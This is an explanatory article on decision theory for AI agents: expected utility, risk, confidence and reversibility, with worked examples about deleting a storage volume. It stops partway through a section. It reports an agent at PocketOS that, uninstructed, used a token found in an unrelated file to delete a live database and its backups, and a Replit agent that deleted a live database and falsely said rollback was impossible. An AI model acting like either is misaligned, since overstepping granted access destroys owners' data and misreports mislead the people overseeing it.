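# Importance, utility, cost, probability, risk, confidence and reversibility in an AI agent's decisions: why they are scored separately

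## The seven quantities and how they differ

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. At each step it must choose an action. Decision theory studies how to choose when results are uncertain, and a standard method is to score every action and take the one with the highest score. This score combines several quantities that people usually keep separate when they discuss a decision. Seven come up repeatedly with agents: importance, utility, cost, probability, risk, confidence and reversibility.

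Suppose an agent looks after a company's storage and finds a volume (a virtual disk) that seems unused. Deleting it saves money, which the company values at 100 points. The agent puts the probability that the volume is unused at 0.98. If the volume is in use, deleting it loses the company 4,000 points. On average, deletion gains 98 points and loses 80, which leaves 18. The agent could instead tidy a folder of old log files. That gains 20 points for certain and uses computing time worth 2 points, which also leaves 18.

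Tidying the folder wastes a few minutes at worst. The deletion goes wrong one time in fifty, and when it does, a customer database may be lost. Most owners would want to be told about the deletion beforehand, but would be annoyed to be told about the folder at all.

Something close to this example happened in April 2026. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch while working on a test system. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored on it. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups.

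### Expected utility and the four actions

The sum that gives both 18s is an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it as a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an act by that outcome's probability given the act, then adding the products.

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o is each possible outcome in turn, P is probability and U is utility. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest total, or any of the tied acts if several share it. If deletion and tidying were the only choices, the agent could pick either.

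The agent could also save a copy of the volume before deleting it, which costs 5 points and cuts the loss from 4,000 to 200. Or it could ask the owner first, which costs 30 points' worth of attention and avoids the loss.

| Action | Expected gain | Expected loss | Cost | Expected utility | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 | 0 | 18 | −4,000 |
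| Tidy the log folder | 20 (certain) | 0 | 2 | 18 | +18 |
| Copy, then delete | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | 5 | 89 | −205 |
| Ask, then delete if unused | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0 | 30 | 68 | −30 |

Copying has by far the best total, because it cuts the expected loss by 76 points and costs only 5 points of storage. Asking removes the remaining 4 points of expected loss but costs 25 points more than copying. Subtracting the cost at the end, as the table does, gives the same total as subtracting it from the utility of every outcome.

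The figures in the table cover only some of the questions an owner might have about a deletion. The full set of questions follows.

| Quantity | Question | Unit or scale | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much does this objective, or this whole matter, count against others? | A weight or a ranking | New priorities, a deadline, an instruction |
| Utility | How good is this outcome for the people the agent acts for? | Points, with an arbitrary zero and unit | What those people would trade for what |
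| Cost | What does the option use up or rule out? | Money, hours, computation, attention; points after conversion | Prices, timings, the owner's calendar |
| Probability | How likely is this outcome if the agent takes the option? | 0 to 1 | Access logs, records of similar volumes |
| Risk | How bad are the worst outcomes, and how widely do outcomes spread? | Several: the largest loss, the chance of passing some threshold, a measure of spread | Signs that losses are larger, or would arrive together |
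| Confidence | How much evidence stands behind an estimate? | Low to high, or a range around the estimate | More checks, better records, sources that disagree |
| Reversibility | Who can undo the effects, how fully, at what cost and until when? | Ordered classes, often with a time limit | A trial restore, the provider's deletion policy |

### What goes into the sum

Probability, utility and cost are inputs to the formula. Importance is how much an objective, or the matter being decided, counts relative to others, and people settle it before anyone judges the options. If the company has a product launch on Friday and storage becomes its lowest priority, the figures for the four actions don't change. Copying first is still the best way to deal with the volume, but it is unclear whether the agent should spend the afternoon on volumes at all. The relative importance of two objectives within the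 decision can also change. If the company comes to care twice as much about keeping its data, relative to saving money, the loss of 4,000 becomes 8,000 and deletion scores −62, although nothing about the volume has changed. In that case importance affects the score by changing utility.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, given the objectives of whoever the agent acts for. Utility differs from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 but a pauper may not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

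Utilities can be set by comparing outcomes with gambles. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *One-Off Decisions*, gives the best outcome a utility of 100 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, it finds the gamble on those two extremes that the agent would consider equally good. An outcome as good as a 35% chance of the best and a 65% chance of the worst gets a utility of 35. On this reading, the 4,000 in the example means that the owner would leave the volume alone unless the probability that it is unused were above roughly 0.976, the threshold above which deletion has the higher expected utility.

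The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so multiplying every figure by ten would not change the ranking of the four actions. Changing the relative spacing between outcomes can change it. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain. With utilities of 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps them in the same order, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Similarly, if freeing the space on the volume is worth 80 points instead of 100, deletion scores −1.6, slightly worse than doing nothing, even though the probability, the cost and the worst outcome are unchanged.

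Cost covers what taking an option uses up or forgoes, including people's attention and the other options it closes off. If the owner is on holiday and reaching her costs 60 points instead of 30, the score for asking first drops from 68 to 38, even though nothing about the volume has changed. The cost of closing off options is harder to estimate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when an agent works in many steps, an early irreversible action limits later corrections, so the cost of a wrong step also includes everything that follows from it.

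Probability is how likely an outcome is if the agent takes the option. The condition matters because many actions change the odds, although deleting a volume does not change whether anybody was using it. Theorists disagree about what the number measures. Many take it as the agent's own degree of belief, while others prefer objective chances or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. On any reading, a small revision can change the decision. If the probability is 0.97 instead of 0.98, and every utility and cost stays the same, deletion scores −23.

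*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates these separate inputs with a delivery robot that may slip and fall down some stairs on its way to collect the mail. Protective pads would reduce the damage from a fall but not its likelihood, and they add weight. A longer route would make a fall less likely but take more time. The best choice depends on how important a quick arrival is, how much the weight matters, how much the reduced damage is worth and how likely a fall is. A designer who knew only each plan's final score could not tell whether to buy better pads or find a better route.

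### What describes the option or the estimate

The formula has no separate term for risk, confidence or reversibility. Risk and reversibility describe an option as a whole, while confidence describes an estimate, which could be any figure in the sum.

Risk is exposure to bad outcomes, in particular how bad the worst ones are and how the outcomes are spread. For a single volume, risk changes only if one of the inputs does, but for several volumes it can change while the inputs stay the same. If the agent deletes fifty volumes, each with the figures above, and gains and losses add up, the expected total is 900 points. If the volumes are unrelated, the company will probably lose at most two that were in use, and the chance of losing more than five is below one in a thousand. If all fifty belong to the same service, they are either all unused or all in use, and there is a 2% chance of losing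 200,000 points. The risk differs between the two cases even though the expected total and each volume's probability, utility and cost are the same.

Confidence is how well supported an estimate is, and so how far new evidence could move it. The agent's 0.98 might come from finding 49 of 50 similar volumes unused, or 4,900 of 5,000. Both records give the same probability and the same score of 18. If one more volume turns up in use, simple proportions put the probability from the short record at 0.961 and the score for deletion at about −61, while the probability from the long record barely changes and deletion scores about 17. Support for the 4,000 can vary too, since it may come from an accountant or from a guess.

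An agent can act on an estimate based on very little evidence. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for Railway, that nobody had told the agent in the PocketOS case to delete a database, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He also writes that agents are often wrong about which system is live and which is a test copy. Railway is not a neutral source, since its own interface had accepted the command.

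Reversibility is how fully someone can undo an action's effects, who can do it, at what cost and for how long. PocketOS could not recover all its data itself because the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The company began rebuilding what it could by hand, but Railway held other copies off-site and restored the data. Abdelwahab explains that a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Within days of the incident, on 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the interface now had the same 48-hour window. An agent was still as likely to delete the wrong volume by mistake, but its owner now had two days to notice and undo the deletion.

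Two outcomes can have the same utility and probability but differ in reversibility. A wrongful deletion might lose 4,000 points because it takes an online shop down for an afternoon, after which everything works as before, or because it permanently destroys some records.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, score reversibility on its own scale of five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They keep it separate from severity, permission and a model's confidence, because an action that someone can later make good may still do serious harm in the meantime. Measurements on databases also support this separation. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models tasks with hidden hazards across nine database engines, and found that the engines in their default state differed less in what a mistake destroyed than in what they allowed people to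 undo. Protected rows were permanently lost in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Those percentages should be read with care, because in more than half of the trials with losses, across all the engines, only a backup table was lost.

An agent's estimate of reversibility can be as wrong as any other. Kaya and colleagues also describe an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 and told the user that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback then restored the data.

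### Two words with double meanings

"Risk" and "confidence" are more confusing than the other five terms because each has a second established meaning that refers to a number used in the sum or calculated from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The second usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and has become standard in many disciplines; some analysts accept no other. One engineer may therefore report the risk of deleting the volume as 2%, another may report it as 80 points, and a third may be worried about losing 4,000 points. The difference between the second and third engineers matters most for agents. A 2% chance of losing 4,000 points is exactly as risky as a certain loss of 80 if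 risk means probability times harm, but far riskier if it means exposure to bad outcomes. Accounts differ on how to measure that difference.

"Confidence" can mean either a probability or the strength of the evidence for it. Decision theorists who treat probability as degree of belief speak of how confident an agent is that something is true, and in machine learning a model's confidence is commonly the probability it gives to its own answer being right. Climate science has a stricter convention, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which was written for the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. Likelihood runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" and stands for ranges of probability. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency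 of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Authors must not interpret confidence as a probability, or write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

The agent's 0.98 is "very likely" on those scales, whatever the confidence. The two scales are not fully independent in use, because Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving a likelihood for an event only where confidence is already high. An agent that reports being "98% confident" that a volume is unused does not follow this convention, and its owner cannot tell from the phrase whether it checked 5,000 volumes or read a file name.

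### Three views on merging them

Whether an agent may merge these quantities depends on the standard it is supposed to choose by. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, argues that someone has to state that standard before anyone can assess a decision, because reasonable standards give different answers. For example, of the four actions, copying and then deleting has the highest expected utility, at 89, but a rule that picks the action with the least bad worst outcome favours tidying the folder, which gains at least 18.

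There are three main views on how to combine these quantities. The first is that one number is enough, because a properly calculated expected utility already includes everything that should affect the choice. The second is that the agent should estimate the quantities separately and combine them by a stated rule, so that people can check and correct each estimate before it goes into the total. The third is that some of the quantities should stay out of the total and act as hard limits that an option must meet however high it scores.

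## The case for a single number

An agent can take only one action at a time, however many quantities it considers. If its choices are consistent, they rank the options. For the storage volume, copying ranks highest, asking comes second, and deleting at once and tidying the log folder tie for last. Assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked options, such as 3, 2, 1 and 1, turns this ranking into scores. An agent that keeps its estimates separate until it decides therefore still ends up with what amounts to one number per option, so its designer may as well calculate that number openly.

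Without a single number to rank its options, an agent's choices can be inconsistent. If it prefers copying to asking, asking to deleting and deleting to copying, it has no best option among the three, and somebody could charge it a small fee for each switch indefinitely. (A related argument, about agents that cannot rank some options at all, is more contested.) Some consistent rankings cannot be reproduced on a single scale, for example when any gain in safety, however tiny, outranks any saving and both vary continuously. But a single scale can reproduce any consistent ranking of four actions.

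The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 1 only record an order. They would not help an agent decide about a new volume with different odds. For that, the agent needs a number for each outcome, such that averaging the numbers, weighted by probability, puts the actions in the right order. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which such numbers exist.

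### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Their theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so all four actions on the storage system are gambles, including the one with a certain result. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem's four axioms, the conditions that the preferences must meet.

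Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, the agent either prefers one or judges them equally good. Judging them equally good is different from having no view. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

Independence means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which one is preferred. If the owner prefers copying to asking, she should still prefer it when there is a 30% chance, either way, that the job will be called off. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain.

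Given these axioms, we can always set utilities by comparing outcomes with gambles. In the storage example, the best outcome (the space is freed at no cost, 100 points) gets a utility of 1, and the worst (live data is lost with no copy, −4,000 points) gets 0. The owner then chooses between the tidied folder, worth 18 points after costs, and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

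*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* proves that, as the probability p of the best outcome rises, the owner switches from the tidied folder to the gamble at a single point. The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, that she always prefers better odds of the better outcome, and that she treats a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles as one gamble with the same overall odds. By continuity, she is indifferent at the switching point, and the value of p there, 0.98, is the utility of the tidied folder. Deleting the volume at once is a gamble with the same odds, a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst, which is why deletion and tidying tied.

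The procedure gives 0.9988 for freeing the space after paying for a copy (95 points) and 0.9256 for deleting a volume in use that has a copy (−205 points). Copying first leads to one or the other, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02. Independence allows the owner to replace each of these outcomes with the gamble on the two extremes that she finds equally good. Copying then becomes one gamble on the extremes, and its chance of the best outcome is

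0.98 × 0.9988 + 0.02 × 0.9256 = 0.9973

Asking first comes to 0.9922, and deleting and tidying each come to 0.98. All four actions are now gambles on the same two outcomes, so the owner should take the one with the highest chance of the better outcome. That chance is the action's expected utility. Multiplying 0.9973 by 4,100 and subtracting 4,000 gives the original 89, apart from rounding.

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematics is therefore very secure, and people disagree about whether the axioms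 are reasonable and what the theorem implies for a real agent.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, an outcome can include anything the owner cares about, which suggests a good reply to the common objection that a single score leaves things out. If she minds not having been asked, "space freed after asking" and "space freed without asking" are different outcomes with different utilities. If she minds a permanent loss more than one that lasts an afternoon, those are different outcomes too. Once the utilities reflect these preferences, a separate penalty for not asking or for permanence would count the same thing twice.

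The reply has two drawbacks. Every distinction adds outcomes, and someone has to find the equivalent gamble for each one. With enough distinctions, almost any pattern of choices can also pass as consistent.

The theorem also does not prove that anyone's preferences do, or should, satisfy the axioms. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which uses a slightly longer list of axioms, defines a rational agent as one that obeys them and leaves readers to decide whether this matches their own idea of rationality.

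Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also doesn't settle where the numbers come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of expected utility. On the first, utand probability are basic and determine what we should prefer; on the second, preferences are basic and the numbers only describe them. On the second reading, "copying has the highest expected utility" means that the owner prefers copying, so it cannot also be her reason for preferring it. An agent has to start from utilities and probabilities, estimating some and calculating the rest, because it does not have its owner's preferences over every possible gamble. The theorem implies that an owner who satisfies the axioms has such utilities, but the agent's estimates of them may still be poor. Using the agent's probabilities is a further assumption, because von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities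 as objective chances, as the encyclopedia notes, and the agent's 0.98 is an estimate from records. Later theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive the probabilities from preferences as well, but need more axioms.

The theorem is about an agent's choices, however the agent arrives at them. An agent that follows a checklist satisfies it if those choices fit the axioms. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent should store or receive only the total, and the calculation above needed every probability and utility separately. Suppose the agent discovers that its copy would be partial, and would cut the loss to 2,000 instead of 200. With the inputs, it can work out that copying now scores 53 and that asking, at 68, is better, but with only the totals it will go on copying.

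*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preferences of several families of language models satisfy all four axioms, and found that models that reason before answering comply more often than those that don't. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. But when prompts asked it to act out fear, it refused nearly every gamble, including good ones. A utility function inferred from a model's choices in one setting may therefore not describe its choices in another.

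### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal over time.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, an agent earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect very many, it might have to learn to recognise and handle pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles and eventually build a company. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but hold that one reward can represent a weighted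 combination of them. They also argue that a method for the general problem will solve special cases, such as learning with several objectives, while a method built for a special case usually will not generalise. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley quote these passages to dispute them in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

The pebble example supports the claim that a simple reward in a complicated world might produce complicated skills. It gives no reason to think that one number can express what a company wants from an agent in charge of its storage. Sutton's original hypothesis addresses that question, and Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when it holds.

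A goal can be treated as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did, in order. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a reward that expresses the goal exists. The reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Calculating it may require a complete memory of the past, which no real agent has. Practical reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

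Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to stay in the same direction and to be multiplied by some factor between 0 and 1, and this factor may depend on the added step but not on the futures. Utility then builds up step by step:

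u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the added step, h is what follows, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the factor.

The storage example breaks this axiom if the record of each step contains only what the agent did and whether the volume was in use. Deleting at once and tidying both score 18, so their difference is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. The two actions should therefore still tie if the agent saves a copy first, but deletion then scores 89, while tidying scores 13 because the copy took 5 points and wasn't needed. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot reproduce these scores, because deleting a volume in use loses 4,000 points without a copy and 200 with one. The fix is to record at each step whether a copy exists. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for one of their examples.

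Some goals fail in other ways. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. In one such task, an agent can take either of two actions in each of two places, but must not take the same action in both. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of the fifth axiom. They also show that maximising one total while keeping another above a fixed level can violate independence and continuity, and that penalising the spread of results can violate the fifth axiom.

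The hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others, and the theorem shows which. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the question as settled on these terms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes a Markov reward for a goal forces that goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether this is appropriate. A designer who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be compared, for example, would have to reject the completeness axiom.

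Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where the preferences belong to a designer who sees more than the agent does. The designer may judge histories by things the agent never observes, such as customer complaints, and give the agent only a number. The theorem therefore allows for an agent that receives only totals, but someone still has to make the separate judgements behind them.

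### Simple sums and expert judgement

The theorems concern ideal preferences, but there is also evidence from psychology that a crude total is often more accurate than a person's overall impression. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) compared the two on tasks where the right answer later became known. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights were not the best-fitting ones, for example because someone had made them all equal, or had picked them at random after deciding only whether each item counted for or against.

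The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The last column uses weights fitted to one set of cases and tested on others.

| What was predicted | People's judgement | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
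| The same students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Clinical psychologists judged the patients from personality test scores. Students made the grade predictions, so only part of the table is about experts. Equal weights beat human judgement in every row, and even random weights did. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three rows out of four, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Fitted weights did better on the patients, where there were 861 cases to fit them to.

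Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing which information matters and in which direction, but bad at combining it. His results support using a mechanical sum for the combining, and they also support keeping the inputs separate, because the sum is calculated from them. For an agent judging whether a volume is unused, Dawes's findings favour scoring several signs one at a time (days since the last read, whether any machine is attached, whether a configuration file mentions it) and adding the scores, rather than reading through the logs and forming an impression.

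He also described a case in which people had to decide what they wanted. Officials and residents in Denver disagreed about which bullets the police should carry. Ballistics experts rated each bullet for stopping power, likely injury and danger to bystanders, and the researchers combined the ratings with equal weights. This produced a bullet that did better than the existing one on the points in dispute. The method spared the experts from deciding how much an injury mattered and the politicians from judging ballistics.

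The evidence has limits. A correlation of 0.60 leaves almost two thirds of the variation in grades unexplained. Sums work well when a higher value on each item reliably points the same way, but they can fail when one fact should override the others. For example, deleting a volume that has had no reads for a year and has no machine attached is still a bad choice if it holds records the company must keep by law. The studies also measured average accuracy over many similar cases, in which no single error was a disaster.

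### Training, tuning and comparing

A single number also has practical advantages. If a change to an agent saves ten minutes a day but slightly raises the chance of losing data, a training algorithm cannot determine whether to keep the change until somebody has specified how much added risk of data loss ten minutes is worth. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the method relies on the user to define a reward that encourages the desired behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues, who want agents to learn from several rewards at once, accept that this generally takes more computation. After training, an operator can change the agent's behaviour by adjusting a few weights in the total, and a company can use the total to rank two versions of the agent.

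A controller published in 2026 shows how this works in a tool-using agent. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built it for agents that answer questions by searching for documents. At each step the controller can choose to answer, retrieve a document, call a tool, check its work or stop. It scores every candidate action by one formula and takes the highest:

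U = Gain − λ₁ × StepCost − λ₂ × Uncertainty − λ₃ × Redundancy

Gain is the expected benefit of the action, StepCost is the resources another step would use, Uncertainty is doubt about whether the evidence so far is sufficient, and Redundancy penalises repeating an earlier search. The language model estimates these signals itself, and the controller clips them to between 0 and 1 so that none can swamp the rest. The operator sets the three weights, the λs. For example, a service that must respond quickly can raise the weight on StepCost.

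Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. They measured answer quality by F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer, and counted the tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processed. ReAct, a common method in which the model decides freely when to reason and when to search, scored 0.266 and used 547 tokens per question. The controller scored 0.236 and used 1,294. A version that recognised reworded repeats of earlier searches used 1,157 tokens with no loss of quality, and Liu and colleagues highlight this 10.6% saving over the basic controller. The improved version still used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct and gave worse answers.

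The formula made the trade-off adjustable. Removing the Gain term raised F1 from 0.238 to 0.262 but more than doubled the number of tokens used. However, the inputs may not have measured what their names suggest. The correlation between the model's estimate of gain and the quality of the final answer was 0.15, and for uncertainty it was 0.01. Liu and colleagues say these are rough signals, not calibrated probabilities.

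The controller can log each component next to the total. When a run is too long, an operator can check whether high uncertainty, a weak penalty for repetition or a low weight on cost was responsible, and change that part alone. Without the components, a single number can rank a poor method first. In their comparison of methods, Liu and colleagues also report F1 divided by tokens, a single measure of efficiency. The method that scored best on it was answering immediately without looking anything up, which had an F1 of 0.07.

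## The case for separate estimates joined by a stated rule

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, usually end up with a total like the ones above. Unlike supporters of a single number, they estimate the inputs separately, often from different sources, and combine them by a decision rule that anyone involved can read. For the storage volume, the 0.98 comes from access logs and records of similar volumes, the 100 and the 4,000 come from the owner, and the 5 points for a copy come from a price list.

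Keeping the figures separate makes it clear which one should change when the agent learns something new. Evidence about whether the volume is in use should change only the probability. Suppose the agent finds that a scheduled job attached the volume last week, and that one in ten volumes with such a job is in use. The score for deleting at once drops from 18 to −310, and the score for copying first drops from 89 to 65. The loss stays at 4,000 because the job isn't evidence of how bad it would be to lose a database. A change in the stakes, such as a new contract with a penalty for lost data, should change only the utility.

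The probability of use and the size of the loss are easy to mix up. An agent that raises its estimated chance of use to 5% "to be safe", because the loss would be so large, counts the loss twice, which makes deletion look less attractive than it should. If the provider then starts keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours, the loss shrinks and the owner can correct the 4,000, but the 5% will still be wrong. Some facts affect both figures. A volume called "customers-live" is more likely to be in use, and losing it would also do more damage, so the agent should change both figures and give a reason for each.

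### The threshold for acting

With two options, the decision rule reduces to a threshold on the probability. Let q be the probability that acting is right. Acting wrongly (a false positive) costs c_FP, and failing to act when acting was right (a false negative) costs c_FN. The expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × c_FP and the expected cost of holding back is q × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

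(1 − q) × c_FP ≤ q × c_FN

and rearranging gives

q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose an agent that monitors disks can wake an engineer when a disk seems about to fail. A needless call loses 100 points and a missed failure loses 1,000. The agent should call whenever the probability of failure is at least 100/1,100, or about 0.091, even though ten in eleven calls at that threshold will be needless.

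The costs are reversed for deleting the volume. Deleting a volume in use costs 4,000, and leaving an unused one alone forgoes 100. Deletion is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the volume is unused is above 4,000/4,100, the earlier figure of 0.976. This means the chance of use must be below 100/4,100, or about 2.44%, and the agent's estimate of 2% is only just below that. Because the threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, the owner can set it by saying that a wrongful deletion is 40 times as bad as a wasted volume, without putting a price on either.

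More options mean more thresholds. If p is the chance that the volume is in use, deleting at once scores 100 − 4,100p, copying first scores 95 − 300p, asking first scores 70 − 100p and leaving the volume alone scores 0. The best option at each value of p is the one with the highest score.

| Chance that the volume is in use | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13% | Delete at once |
| 0.13% to 12.5% | Copy, then delete |
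| 12.5% to 70% | Ask, then delete if unused |
| Above 70% | Leave it alone |

Once copying is possible, the 2.44% threshold no longer matters much, because copying is better than immediate deletion at any chance of use above 0.13%. The table also shows that copying would still be best if the agent's 2% estimate were six times too low. If the owner's attention were scored at 10 points instead of 30, asking would be best when the chance of use was between 2.5% and 90%, and nobody would have to check the logs again to make that change.

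### Executing, asking or refusing

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a controller that uses thresholds of this kind for robots that take spoken or written instructions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks an object or ability it would need) or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask a question or refuse. The operator sets a loss for each combination of condition and action, and the controller picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

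| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds follow from the losses in the table. Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe. Executing an unsafe instruction has a loss 18 higher than asking about it (20 − 2), and asking about a clear one has a loss 1 higher than executing it. The robot should therefore execute only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/(18 + 1), or about 0.947. If the instruction is 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be unsafe, the robot should ask. If the alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the threshold is 5/6. Raising the loss for an unsafe execution from 20 to 50 moves the first threshold to 48/49 but doesn't change the boundary for refusing, so the robot asks more often without refusing more often.

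Derner also treats a question as worth asking only if its cost plus the expected cost of deciding after the reply is lower than the expected cost of executing or refusing straight away. This is the standard test for the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to choose after learning something. In the storage example, the owner's answer is worth 80 points to an agent that would otherwise delete at once, but only 9 to one that would otherwise copy first. The question costs 30 points, so it is worth asking only for the first agent.

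To estimate the probabilities, the controller asks a language model ten times which condition applies and once for graded scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and danger. It converts the answers into probabilities with a regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions. Derner then froze the regression and tested it with three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when a prompt only asked the model to choose and 0.57 when the prompt also included the table of losses. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests under any of the six model settings.

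The most relevant comparison is with the prompt that states the losses, because both methods had the same stakes. CATWAY incurred significantly lower losses than that prompt in all six settings on household instructions, but in only two of six settings in two new robot domains and two of six on a benchmark by other researchers. It also used eleven model answers per decision instead of one, and had labelled examples that the prompt lacked. Two simpler rules fitted to the same examples did about as well as CATWAY outside the household instructions. The decisions were based on text alone, and no robot carried them out.

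Keeping the probabilities separate from the losses let Derner recalculate every decision under ten other loss tables, using the stored probabilities and without querying the models again. When the loss for an unsafe execution varied from 5 to 100, CATWAY's average loss in the new robot domains stayed between 0.05 and 0.09.

A stated rule still needs good probabilities. The ten answers were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model. In those cases, a version that used only these votes relied on a fitted value for the probability of each of the three conditions that received no votes. With the losses above, it executes an instruction after a unanimous "clear" vote only if that value is below 1/28, about 3.6%. The value was higher in two of the six settings, and in those this version never executed a clear instruction. Adding the graded scores to the votes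 fixed the problem.

### Giving the model the probability

A language model can apply the decision rule itself, without a separate program. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates the probabilities first, puts them in the prompt next to the costs, and lets the model work out what to do.

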